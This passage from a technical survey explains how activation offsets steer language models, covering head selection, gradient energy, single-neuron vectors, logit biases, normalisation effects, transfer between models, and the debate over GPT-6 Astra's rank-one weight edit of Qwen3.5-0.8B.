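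Inference-time intervention (Li et al., 2023) selects attention heads by how accurately a simple classifier can tell true answers from false ones using each head's output. The researcher runs the model on both kinds of answer, records each head's output at the last token, and trains a logistic regression (a "probe") for each head. The heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out answers receive the offset, which is a difference between activations on true and false answers.

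Probe accuracy measures whether information is present in a head's output. It does not measure whether changing that output would change the answer. Yin, Ye and Durrett (2024), in *LOFIT*, proposed a selection step that depends on the task loss instead. They multiply the output of every head by trainable scaling factors,

$$z_i \;\to\; (1 + A_i) \odot z_i,$$

and train only the vectors $A_i$, with a penalty on their size that pushes most of them towards zero. The heads with the longest $A_i$ are the ones the task seems to need. LoFiT keeps about 3% of them (32 heads in Llama 2 7B), discards the scaling factors, and trains one offset for each remaining head by gradient descent. The final intervention on Llama 2 7B has $32 \times 128 = 4{,}096$ numbers, as many as a single offset on its residual stream.

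The LoFiT paper tests its method on three tasks with at most 500 training examples each. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. In MQuAKE, as used here, the model must suppose that some fact is different and reason from it. In CLUTRR, it must work out family relationships that take two steps to infer. Llama 2 7B averaged 38.8 over four scores from these tasks when unmodified, 46.4 with inference-time intervention, and 74.3 with LoFiT. Representation engineering, which adds a contrast vector to a whole layer, reached 53.8. The results for Llama 2 13B and Gemma-7B were nearly the same.

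LoFiT differs from inference-time intervention in how it chooses the heads and in how it finds the offsets, so the 28-point gap could come from either. Yin and colleagues separated the two by training offsets on heads chosen in other ways. Across all three models and tasks, LoFiT's heads averaged 73.4, heads chosen by probe accuracy 71.9, and random heads 69.4. The decomposition is easiest to see in Llama 2 7B alone. (These averages use one TruthfulQA score where the figures above use two.)

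| Heads | Offsets | Llama 2 7B average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 37.3 |
| Highest probe accuracy | Contrast | 45.4 |
| Random | Trained | 68.8 |
| Highest probe accuracy | Trained | 72.5 |
| Largest scaling factors (LoFiT) | Trained | 73.7 |

Trained offsets on random heads score 23 points higher than contrast offsets on carefully chosen heads. With trained offsets, LoFiT's head selection scores about 5 points higher than random selection and 1 point higher than selection by probes. Most of LoFiT's advantage thus comes from gradient training, which is consistent with the comparisons of contrast and trained vectors on *AxBench*.

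The averages hide some variation between tasks. On TruthfulQA, Llama 2 7B scored 58.1 with LoFiT's heads and 46.6 with random ones. On CLUTRR the scores were 89.7 and 88.0, and in the 13-billion-parameter model random heads scored slightly higher, 90.7 to 89.7. Each figure is an average over only two training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little. Yin and colleagues also swapped heads between tasks and found that heads selected for a task could outperform heads selected for a different one. The choice of heads seems to matter most when few heads can do what a task requires.

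Two of the alternatives did surprisingly badly. One trained offsets on every head, kept the heads with the longest offsets, and retrained those. It averaged 69.9, hardly better than random selection. As with the biases in BERT, the parameters that changed most were not the most useful ones to train. Yin and colleagues suspect that the scaling factors work better because they can only strengthen or weaken what a head already produces, which leaves less room for overfitting during selection.

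The other alternative was to put the offsets in the layers where a probe was most accurate. For Llama 2 7B, this meant all 32 heads of one layer, which add a single constant vector to the residual stream. That model averaged 70.7, higher than with random heads. But Llama 2 13B scored only 31.5 on TruthfulQA, compared with 29.1 with no offset and 54.3 with random heads across the network. Putting all the offsets in one layer is risky because that layer may be a poor choice.

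JoLA (2025), a later method by Lai, Fraser and Titov, learns which heads to change while it trains the vectors. It does this with a set of trained gates, which also determine whether it adds an offset to a head's output, rescales the output or does both. This takes one training run, whereas LoFiT takes two and needs someone to set the number of heads in advance.

### Predicting which layer will respond

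Trying every layer in turn is slow, especially with reinforcement learning. Vakada and colleagues propose a quantity that can be computed before training begins. Let $J$ be the objective, here the expected reward, and $g$ its gradient with respect to all the parameters, including offsets that are still zero. Training that may change only a subset $S$ of the parameters can follow only the part of $g$ that lies in $S$, written $P_S g$. The accessible gradient energy is the squared length of that part:

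$$E_S = \|P_S\, g\|^2.$$

The reason to care about $E_S$ is a bound on how much one training step must achieve. Suppose the objective is smooth, so that for some constant $M$ and any change $d$ to the parameters $w$,

$$J(w + d) \;\ge\; J(w) + g \cdot d - \frac{M}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

A gradient step restricted to $S$ is $d = \eta P_S g$, where $\eta$ is the step size. Since $g \cdot P_S g = \|P_S g\|^2$, substituting gives

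$$J(w + d) - J(w) \;\ge\; \eta\left(1 - \frac{M\eta}{2}\right) E_S \;\ge\; \frac{\eta}{2}\, E_S$$

whenever $\eta \le 1/M$. The number of trainable parameters appears nowhere in the bound. If the gradient is 4 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, their energies are 16 and 0.01. With $\eta = 0.1$, the guaranteed improvement is 0.8 from training the former and 0.0005 from training the latter.

For an offset the quantity has a simple reading. Since an offset's gradient is a sum over tokens, the energy of layer $l$ is

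$$E_l = \Big\| \sum_t \nabla_{h_t} J \Big\|^2.$$

Suppose two tokens have gradients $(2, 1)$ and $(2, -1)$. The gradients sum to $(4, 0)$, so the energy is 16. If the gradients are instead $(2, 1)$ and $(-2, -1)$, the sum and the energy are zero, even though a separate change at each token would help just as much as before. A layer has high energy when the same shift would improve the output at many tokens, which is the only kind of improvement a fixed vector can make.

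To test the idea, Vakada and colleagues chose nine layers from early, middle and late parts of the network. For each layer, they computed $E_l$ from a single batch of 16 problems, then trained an offset of 3,584 numbers in that layer alone. The energies differed by orders of magnitude. Ranking the layers by energy gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy after training, with a Spearman correlation of 0.917 ($p = 0.0013$).

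This is a strong result, because the theorem covers only one step from the starting point and the agreement held after many steps of training. But nine layers are too few to show whether energy predicts more than a simpler rule such as "avoid the layers at this depth", and no one has extended the test to heads or contrast vectors. Sinii's group ran a fuller layer-by-layer sweep, though mainly to study what the vectors do.

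If energy is what matters, the same number of parameters should give different results in different places, and it does. With the same label-free training and 100,352 trainable parameters each, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.7% on MATH-500 with offsets on its feed-forward outputs and 69.3% with LoRA. On LogicVista, which tests reasoning about images, a related model scored 43.4% with offsets and 35.9% with LoRA, below its untrained score of 37.5%.

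In the LoRA comparison, matching the parameter count limited LoRA to rank one on the query matrices of 14 layers. Biases on queries also worked poorly in Huang's experiments. A small LoRA elsewhere might do better, so these figures are better evidence that location matters than that offsets beat LoRA.

Vakada and colleagues also tried an intervention with the same number of parameters, a rank-one map at the output of 14 layers that adds a variable amount of a fixed direction. On MATH-500 it reached 73.9% at its best point during training but averaged 67.0% at the end, with a standard deviation of 12.8 points between runs. The offsets did not collapse in this way. Because energy is measured before the first training step, it is a poor predictor of whether training will stay stable. High energy would therefore be a reason to try a location, but it would not guarantee success.

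### Single neurons

The smallest component that can supply a direction is one neuron of a feed-forward block. Write $a_n$ for the activation of neuron $n$ after the nonlinear function, and $w_n$ for column $n$ of $W_{\text{down}}$. The block's output is then

$$W_{\text{down}}\, a = \sum_n a_n w_n.$$

Each neuron adds a fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore interpret neurons by what they add to the stream as well as by what activates them.

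Adding a constant $c$ to $a_n$ adds $c\,w_n$ to the stream at every token, so it is an ordinary offset along $w_n$, a column of $W_{\text{down}}$. The effect of a constant added before the nonlinear function varies with the input. Qwen2.5-7B has 18,944 such columns per layer in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Anyone who wants a steering vector could look for a suitable column before computing or training a new one.

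Researchers long considered single neurons unpromising places to add an offset, since one neuron often activates on several unrelated kinds of text. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron adds to the model is less mixed. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when this neuron activates does not mention John, so someone choosing a steering vector from such descriptions would overlook it.

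The sign also needs checking. In models with gated feed-forward blocks, an activation can be negative, and this neuron contributes "John" when its activation is negative, by adding $-w_n$. Adding $+w_n$ as a steering vector would push the model away from the name.

Shone and Dunlap also moved neuron outputs to other layers and found that the outputs keep roughly the same meaning across most of the network. The choice of layer therefore matters less for interpretation, though this doesn't mean a vector will steer equally well from each layer.

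*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the companion study, compares neuron vectors with trained methods for steering models and detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, using the passages that activate them most, automated descriptions, and a tool for interpreting their output vectors. This procedure needs no labelled examples of the behaviour or further training. The chosen vectors steered open models about as well as trained methods did. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons beat keyword search but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

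On *AxBench*, the difference of means showed the opposite pattern, detecting concepts well but producing them poorly. This is probably because later layers were trained alongside $w_n$ and already respond to it, while a contrast vector may include differences that have no effect on later layers. If the result holds for more behaviours, there is less reason to train a steering vector when the model already has a suitable neuron. Steering with $w_n$ would not help with a task such as solving mathematics problems, which no single column is likely to cover.

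An offset made from a neuron adds the neuron's vector $w_n$ at every token, whereas the neuron itself adds it in some contexts and hardly at all in others. This is why Shone and Dunlap call a neuron a "context-gated steering vector". In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven a neuron's contribution is in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model that sends each token to a few of many small feed-forward blocks. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these blocks on every pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its most extreme activations, roughly the top and bottom 3%.

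The *Neuron Persona Library* shows what happens when someone does this to every neuron in a model. Its makers took Qwen3-8B, which has 442,368 feed-forward neurons, and added each neuron's vector to the stream on its own, once in each direction, before asking "Who are you?". They set the offset's length by the stream itself:

$$h \;\to\; h \pm \alpha\, r\, \frac{w_n}{\|w_n\|},$$

where $r$ is the median length of the residual stream at that layer. They started at $\alpha = 1.25$ and tried 1.0, 0.75 and 0.5 if the reply was incoherent. At the highest setting the offset is longer than a typical activation, far beyond what one neuron would ordinarily contribute.

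In 34,220 of 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Pushing one neuron in layer 7 made it say that it was a smallpox virus. When 580 of the clearest cases were rerun with the prompts batched in three different ways, 536 gave the same persona. These results all come from a single prompt, and a language model assigned the labels. The published method doesn't include a comparison with random vectors of the same length, so some personas may result from a push of that size in almost any direction rather than from the specific neuron.

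## What a fixed offset does as it passes through the model

The effect of an offset is easiest to trace at the output of the last layer, where only the final normalisation and the output matrix $W_U$ separate it from the logits. Leaving normalisation aside for a moment, an offset $b$ adds $W_U b$ to the logits, so each token in the vocabulary gains or loses the same amount in every context. The probabilities change by amounts that do depend on the context. If the offset adds $c$ to one token's logit and nothing to the others, the softmax changes that token's probability from $p$ to

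$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{c}}{1 - p + p\,e^{c}},$$

which multiplies its odds, $p/(1-p)$, by $e^c$. As with attention weights, $c = 1$ takes a probability of 0.50 to 0.73 but 0.01 only to about 0.027, and it takes 0.99 to 0.996. A constant push matters most where the model was close to undecided. A token with a probability of one in a million would need $c \approx 14$ to reach 0.5.

### Learned logit biases

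Users of some commercial models can set such constants by hand. OpenAI accepts a value from −100 to 100 for each token and warns that the effect depends on the model and the prompt. A value of −100 on "time" almost always prevents the model from choosing that token, but the model can still write "Time" or build the word from smaller tokens.

Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, learned a constant logit offset for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They start from the ideal correction, which adds $\log Z(x, y_{<t}, y)$ to the logit of each possible next token $y$. Here $Z$ is the probability that the model ends up with a correct answer to problem $x$ if it has written $y_{<t}$ and chooses $y$ next. This correction changes with every word of the answer, so a fixed vector can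 reproduce its effect only if the differences in $\log Z$ between tokens are the same in every context.

The fixed vector uses an average instead. The model answers many problems, a program checks the answers, and the estimate for token $y$ over $M$ sampled positions is

$$\hat Z(y) = \frac{1}{M}\sum \frac{\mathbf{1}[y_t = y]\;\mathbf{1}[\text{answer correct}]}{p_0(y \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

Dividing by the model's own probability $p_0$ stops common tokens from scoring well merely because they are common. The bias is the centred logarithm of $\hat Z(y)$, with a small constant added to $\hat Z(y)$ first to avoid $\log 0$. None of this requires gradients or access to the weights.

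The logit bias raised accuracy on the 5,000 problems of the MATH test from 30.3% to 33.1%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 points on each figure. The gain on GSM8K, a set of school problems, was within the margin of error. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the gain was three more correct answers out of 45. LoRA did better, and the difference was much larger when the aim was shorter answers. The logit bias cut Llama's average answer on MATH from 941 tokens to 864, while LoRA cut it to 466.

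The learned vector raised the probability of 137 of the tokens that appeared in new answers and lowered that of 5,602. The marker that ends the text was among the tokens it raised most, while those it lowered most included "Question", "Examples" and "Lesson", which tend to begin a new exercise or the rest of a copied web page. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the bias keeps the model from drifting but can't supply the mathematics. The low starting score supports this conclusion. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that the same unsteered model scored 52.5% on a 500-problem sample of MATH with a different prompt, so a better prompt may well do more than the bias does.

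An offset at the last layer is more restricted than a logit bias. In Qwen2.5-7B, its 3,584 numbers determine roughly 152,000 logit changes, so it can't raise one token's logit without also changing the logits of tokens with similar output vectors. The offset also passes through the final normalisation.

### Normalisation and strength

RMSNorm rescales every vector to the same length, apart from the learned scales $\gamma$, so whatever an offset adds shrinks the rest of the vector. If an activation has length 100 and an offset at right angles to it has length 10, their sum has length 100.5 and the original activation keeps 99.5% of its size after normalisation. It keeps 71% with an offset of length 100, and 32% with one of length 300.

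For small offsets, the formula in *Chaos in reason* (2026) for the derivative of RMSNorm gives the change in the normalised vector, again leaving out $\gamma$:

$$\Delta \;\approx\; \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}(h)}\left(b - \frac{h \cdot b}{\|h\|^2}\,h\right).$$

The bracket removes the part of $b$ that points along $h$. Adding that part only changes the activation's length, and normalisation undoes this. The factor in front divides what remains by the size of the activation, so the same offset has less effect on a larger activation.

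Size varies a great deal within a model. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) finds that the length of the residual stream grows roughly exponentially with depth, which means that an offset strong enough to overwhelm an early layer may be negligible near the end. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) therefore sets the strength as a fraction of each activation's length:

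$$h \;\to\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{b}{\|b\|},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. This makes strengths comparable across layers and models, but the addition is no longer strictly constant, because its length varies from token to token. A single very large entry can also crowd out the others. In video generators, *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) shows that amplifying such an entry weakens what the network's blocks add to that token.

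Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, prove what happens when the strength grows without limit. Each later block reads a normalised copy of the stream, so its output stays bounded however large $\alpha b$ becomes. The term $\alpha b$ itself keeps growing and eventually dominates the final normalisation, and the logits approach

$$W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(b).$$

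This expression no longer contains the prompt, so the model makes the same prediction whatever the user wrote. When a vector for joy was added at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

Between these extremes, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Suppose an offset adds $\alpha m_z$ to the logit of token $z$. Then

$$\frac{dp_z}{d\alpha} = p_z\,(m_z - \bar m), \qquad \bar m = \sum_{z'} p_{z'} m_{z'}.$$

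A token's probability rises with $\alpha$ while its push $m_z$ is above the average push, but the average also rises as probability moves to the tokens with the largest pushes. For example, if three tokens have probabilities 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 and pushes of 0, 1 and 2, the second token's probability peaks at 0.32 when $\alpha = 2.25$. At $\alpha = 5$ it has fallen to 0.06, and the third token has 0.94. The value of $\alpha$ at the peak depends on the starting probabilities, so the best strength differs between prompts.

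Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove the rise and fall for a simplified model in which only the step to the logits follows the offset. They also test eleven language models, mostly adding the vector in a middle layer, and find the same pattern. For a model that fits its training data perfectly, they show that the loss on that data increases in proportion to $\alpha^2$ when $\alpha$ is small, so halving a weak offset cuts the added loss to a quarter. This result concerns average loss on ordinary text, so an offset can still improve a particular skill.

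### Training one vector at a time

A vector trained alone at one layer is easier to interpret than a full set of vectors, because no other offset can compensate for it or depend on it. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by Sinii's group to their study of bias-only reinforcement learning, repeats the training separately for each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

The scores below are averages over six math tests. "Sampled" means software draws each token at random according to its probability, as in training, and "greedy" means it always takes the most likely token.

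| Vectors trained | Qwen, sampled | Qwen, greedy | Llama, sampled | Llama, greedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 | 21.5 |
| Last layer only | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 | 21.6 |
| Second-to-last layer only | 36.9 | 39.6 | 20.1 | 23.1 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 | 43.9 | 24.7 | 26.6 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 | – |
| Full fine-tuning | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 | 28.4 |

(The published greedy score for all layers of Llama repeats the sampled one digit for digit, down to every individual test. That looks like a copying slip, hence the dash.)

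In Qwen, a single vector in any one of the first 23 layers recovers between 73% and 90% of the gain that vectors in all 28 layers give under random sampling. The best single vector is in layer 16, counting from 0. Under greedy decoding, several single vectors match or beat the full set. Sinii's group infer that one vector can activate the right mechanism but can't raise the probabilities of the right tokens enough for random sampling to pick them reliably.

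In the greedy columns, both unsteered models score about 10 points higher than under sampling, with no training. For Llama, this is most of the gain from a single vector under sampling, and the last-layer vector adds only 0.1 points to the greedy score. Qwen's gains are larger, at 14 to 19 points for the single vectors in the table.

In Qwen, vectors in layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21, compared with 35.5 in layer 22 and 38.2 in layer 25. The researchers trained more vectors at successive points between layers 24 and 25 and traced the problem to the normalisation at the start of layer 25. A vector placed just after this step worked nearly as well as one in layer 25. It isn't clear why this normalisation should be worse than the others. The offset also remains in the unnormalised stream and reaches the output of layer 25, where a vector works well, so the way layer 25 responds to the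 offset must be part of the problem.

### The last two layers

Qwen's last-layer vector mostly promotes the word "To". Of all the tokens' output vectors, the one for "To" is closest to it, with a cosine similarity of 0.37. On 1,000 problems, the largest increases in probability were for "To" as the first word of the answer. The vector adds the same push at every position, but "To" is already plausible at the start of an answer, whereas in the middle of an equation its probability is so small that it remains tiny after the push.

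Sinii's group then put "To" at the start of the unsteered model's answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about 75% of the gain from the vector. The word presumably leads into a phrase like "To solve this problem, we first", after which the model works through the steps. Most of the vector's benefit therefore came from changing how the answer begins, which a user could do by typing one word.

In Llama the favoured opening is "Step", but the match is weaker, and the vector's highest similarity to any token is 0.12. Starting the answer with "Step" also improved accuracy. Under greedy decoding it did better than the vector, possibly because the vector continues to act after the first word and disrupts the rest of the answer. Vectors trained on a second set of problems favoured the same two words.

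A vector added in the second-to-last layer still passes through the final layer's attention and feed-forward blocks. To find out which block matters, the researchers added the trained vector at different points inside the final layer. When the vector bypassed the whole layer, Qwen did about as well as it did with the last-layer vector. When the vector bypassed only attention, more than half of the gain remained, which suggests the feed-forward block is the main contributor.

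Adding the vector to the input of a single value projection in the attention block recovered the rest of the gain. Adding it to the input of any one query or key projection had little effect. An offset on the values only adds a constant to the attention output, so a vector added between the two blocks should produce the full gain. A vector trained there scored 38.8, in line with the original. In Llama, about 70% of the gain bypassed attention and no single head accounted for the remainder, but a vector trained between the blocks again matched the original, at 19.9 against 20.1.

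Because the feed-forward block is nonlinear, the same offset passing through it can favour different words in different places. Qwen's vector favoured "To" as the opening word, and at one point it replaced "solution" with "calculations", which may keep the model from finishing too early. It also favoured line breaks and the symbol that starts a Python comment, where the model often sets out its working.

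### How an early offset changes on the way

Vectors in most layers of Qwen give similar accuracy. A simple explanation would be that a vector added at an early layer becomes a later layer's own trained vector by the time it reaches that layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tests this by running the model with and without the early vector and subtracting the activations at every later layer to get the shift the vector causes there.

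One layer after the offset is added, the shift is still nearly uniform across tokens. In Qwen, the average cosine similarity between the shift at a single token and the mean shift is at least 0.8. It then declines as later blocks respond to the offset in ways that depend on the text, but it stays around 0.3 or higher. The shift's similarity to the later layers' own vectors falls further. For the shift caused by the layer-10 vector, it is 0.51 with the layer-11 vector, 0.18 with the layer-16 vector and less than 0.1 with the layer-20 vector.

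Orthogonal vectors can still have the same effect, so the researchers trained new vectors in layers 14 and 15 that were constrained to be orthogonal to the originals. These did worse, and a third orthogonal vector did worse still. This makes it less likely that the early and late vectors are interchangeable, although the test covered only two adjacent layers.

At the end of the network, the shifts become more uniform again. The average final shifts caused by vectors in any two layers before the last have a similarity of at least 0.75, but their similarity to the last-layer vector is only about 0.21. Training could have produced this shared shift at the last layer, yet it produced a different one. If the last-layer vector is roughly the best constant shift available at that point, the additional accuracy from earlier vectors must come from the part of their shift that varies with the text.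 For the layer-16 vector, this part makes up roughly half of the squared length, since the similarity between individual final shifts and their mean is 0.7.

For some questions, though, an early offset acts much like a constant push on the logits. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the tokens of one sentence in a prompt and asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it had detected an injected thought. With a strength of 5 at layer 0, the logit of "YES" rose by 3.19 relative to "NO". It rose by 3.22 for control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Before steering, "NO" was ahead by 3.96, so on average the offset raised the share of "YES" from about 2% to 32% for both kinds of question. Tests that judge a steering vector by yes-or-no answers therefore need control questions like these.

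The same offset also carried information that a constant push could not. When the vector was added to one of ten sentences and the prompt asked which one, the model chose correctly up to 88% of the time for offsets in the first few layers, but no more often than chance for offsets in layers 11 to 20. Hahami and colleagues found that the attention heads just after the offset shifted their attention towards the altered sentence, but that the model needed many more layers to turn this into an answer. Over the same layers, the shift along the injected direction faded roughly exponentially. The residual stream passes an offset on unchanged, so at a steered token this shift can shrink only if later blocks add something in the opposite direction.

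### Transfer to related models

An offset's effect depends on how later layers process it, and further training changes those layers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* measures how much of the benefit remains when a complete set of vectors is moved to another model with the same dimensions. "Base" is the original model, "Instruct" is the version trained to follow instructions, and "Math" is a version trained further on mathematics. A score of 0 means no change from the unsteered model, and 1 means the same gain as from vectors trained on the receiving model.

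| Vectors from | Receiving model | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | Instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base | Math | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct | Base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct | Math | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Math | Base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Math | Instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

The negative score reflects a small loss. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct already averaged 35.8 on the mathematics tests, and its own vectors raised this by only 3.1 points. The Math vectors lowered it to 34.8, even though they had raised the accuracy of the closely related untuned base model from 12.0 to 30.0. The score of −0.34 is this drop of about one point divided by the 3.1-point gain.

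People usually update a model by training it further, so the relevant transfers are those from Base to the other two versions. The vectors kept between 55% and 94% of their gain after instruction training, but only about a third after the additional training on mathematics. The 55% to 94% range may itself be optimistic. Llama's 0.74 comes from a test that gave the Instruct model prompts in the base model's format, and its score without steering was only 3.3. With the chat format used in the other experiments, the base model's vectors changed the Instruct model's score from 11.8 to 11.7, while its own vectors raised it to 26.1.

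An offset that worked before an update may therefore keep most of its effect, lose it or do mild harm, and the old test results aren't enough to tell which. It needs testing again on the new model with the prompt format that people will use. If it fails, retraining could start from the old vector.

Steering vectors are harder to transfer between models trained separately from scratch. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) finds that the directions in one such model are rotated relative to those in another, so a vector copied across unchanged can push the wrong way. The paper proposes estimating the rotation from one batch of activations and applying it to the vector before using it. The experiments used a two-layer transformer and Pythia-70m, which has 70 million parameters, while the models in the table have at least 1.5 billion. It is therefore uncertain whether a single rotation would be enough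 for a large model.

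## How adding an offset differs from editing weights

A model's owner can also change its behaviour by editing the weights, and sometimes the result is almost the same as adding an offset. The two methods differ in how much the added amount varies with the input.

### Offsets and rank-one edits

An offset changes the output of a matrix from $Wx$ to $Wx + b$. A weight edit replaces $W$ with $W + \Delta W$, and the output becomes

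$$(W + \Delta W)x = Wx + \Delta W x.$$

Unlike $b$, the added term $\Delta W x$ depends on the input. In a rank-one edit, $\Delta W = uv^\top$ and

$$\Delta W x = (v \cdot x)\,u.$$

The edit always adds the direction $u$, and $v$ determines how much of it each input receives. For example, $u$ could be $(1,-1)$, with three inputs whose first number varies a lot and whose second stays close to 2.

| Input $x$ | Offset $b = (2,-2)$ adds | Edit with $v = (1,0)$ adds | Edit with $v = (0,1)$ adds |
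| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (0, 2.0) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) | (2.0, −2.0) |
| (1, 2.1) | (2, −2) | (1, −1) | (2.1, −2.1) |
| (4, 1.9) | (2, −2) | (4, −4) | (1.9, −1.9) |

The weight edit has the same effect as an offset when $v = (0,1)$, but when $v = (1,0)$ it has no effect on one input and a large effect on another.

Most edits fall somewhere between these cases. If $\mu$ is the average input, then

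$$\Delta W x = \Delta W \mu + \Delta W (x - \mu),$$

where $\Delta W \mu$ is a constant that an offset could supply and the rest varies with the input. For a rank-one edit, let $m$ be the mean of $v \cdot x$ and $s$ its standard deviation. The constant part then makes up $m^2/(m^2 + s^2)$ of the average squared size of what the edit adds. This share is 99.8% for $v = (0,1)$ in the table and 49% for $v = (1,0)$.

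Conversely, an offset can be converted exactly into a weight edit only if some entry of $x$ never changes. Textbooks sometimes write a bias as an extra column of $W$ that multiplies an input fixed at 1. Models without bias terms have no such input, but some of their activations are nearly constant.

### GPT-6 Astra's edit of Qwen

A rank-one edit drew wide attention in November 2026. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make the small model Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without using gradients. Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts.

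Qwen3.5-0.8B writes out its reasoning before it answers, and it often repeats the same few lines until it runs out of room. On MATH-500, 93% of its answers ran into the limit of 32,768 tokens. Astra changed 64 columns in each of two matrices. With 1,024 numbers per column, that makes

$$2 \times 64 \times 1{,}024 = 131{,}072$$

weights, about 0.016% of the model. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and the share of answers that hit the limit fell to 33%. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 21% to 62%, because looping had also ruined many of those answers.

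Barry (2026), in *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?*, describes the steps that led to the edit, using the logs that Takehi's group released. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each consisting of some productive reasoning and a looping version of it. It ran all eight through Qwen, averaged the residual stream over each kind of text, and scaled the difference to length 1:

$$u = \frac{\bar h_{\text{loop}} - \bar h_{\text{productive}}}{\|\bar h_{\text{loop}} - \bar h_{\text{productive}}\|}.$$

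This loop direction is a difference of means, computed in the same way as an ordinary steering vector. Astra then used it to change $W_{\text{down}}$ in layers 15 and 19. Column $w_j$ of that matrix is the vector that neuron $j$ adds to the stream, and $u \cdot w_j$ measures how far it points towards looping. The edit subtracts a multiple of that component:

$$w_j \;\to\; w_j - \alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)\,u.$$

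If $u = (1,0)$, a column $(3,4)$ becomes $(0,4)$ at $\alpha = 1$ and no longer contributes to looping. At $\alpha = 6$ it becomes $(-15,4)$, so the neuron's contribution to looping is five times its original size, with the opposite sign. Astra tested several versions on practice problems.

| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
| --- | --- |
| None | about 9% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 1$ | 33% |
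| Every column, $\alpha = 2$ | 43% |
| Every column, $\alpha = 3$ | 48% |
| Random direction | 12.5% |
| 64 columns per layer, $\alpha = 6$ | 55% |

The 64 columns are those that added most of $u$ on looping text. Barry estimates that Astra took 15 minutes to find $u$ and about eight hours to choose the columns and the strength.

Since every edited column changes by a multiple of $u$, the edit to each matrix has the form $uv^\top$, where $v_j = -\alpha\,(u \cdot w_j)$ for edited columns and zero for the others. At a token with neuron activations $a$, the edit adds $(v \cdot a)\,u$ to the stream.

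### The dispute over what Astra did

Takehi's group present the result as evidence that language models can "natively" read and write weights. They predict that such models will soon replace optimisers like Adam, the usual algorithm for gradient training.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, reply that Astra had applied activation steering. Their case is easiest to see in the trials that changed every column. Write $y = W_{\text{down}}\,a$ for the block's original output. After the edit, the output is

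$$y - \alpha\,(u \cdot y)\,u.$$

Software could make this change to $y$ while the model runs, without changing any weights. At $\alpha = 1$, the operation is directional ablation, which removes one direction from an activation. *Tree-Ising* (2026) notes that ablation can be folded into the weights. *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), where "bias" means prejudice, had already used a similar formula with an adjustable strength. It scales a steering vector by the input's projection onto that vector, so inputs that show more prejudice receive a larger correction.

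The final 64-column edit works the same way, except that it measures only what those 64 neurons add. Wang and colleagues call this context-dependent steering because the strength is a linear function of the current activations, while the direction is fixed. They also trained a "sensing vector" to replace $v$, which improved the results further. Barry derives the same formula and writes that "a steering vector does the same job".

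Honnibal (2026) raises a different objection in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*. The summary by Takehi's group, Honnibal argues, gives the impression that Astra improved Qwen "just by looking at the raw weights". Astra did work from printed weights alone in some of the group's experiments, but those used networks of 17,000 to 172,000 weights. For Qwen, Astra wrote Python programs and ran the model on practice problems, much as a human engineer would.

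The steering formula and the weight formula are equal apart from rounding, which leaves little to argue about in what the edit computes. "Natively" is a claim about how Astra found the edit. The logs record a standard contrast method followed by trial and error, which supports the critics.

Barry also replaced the eight-hour search with a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. It keeps $u$ and chooses the $v$ with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_j |v_j|$, subject to

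$$v \cdot a_t \le -\delta \;\text{ on looping tokens}, \qquad |v \cdot a_t| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ on productive tokens}.$$

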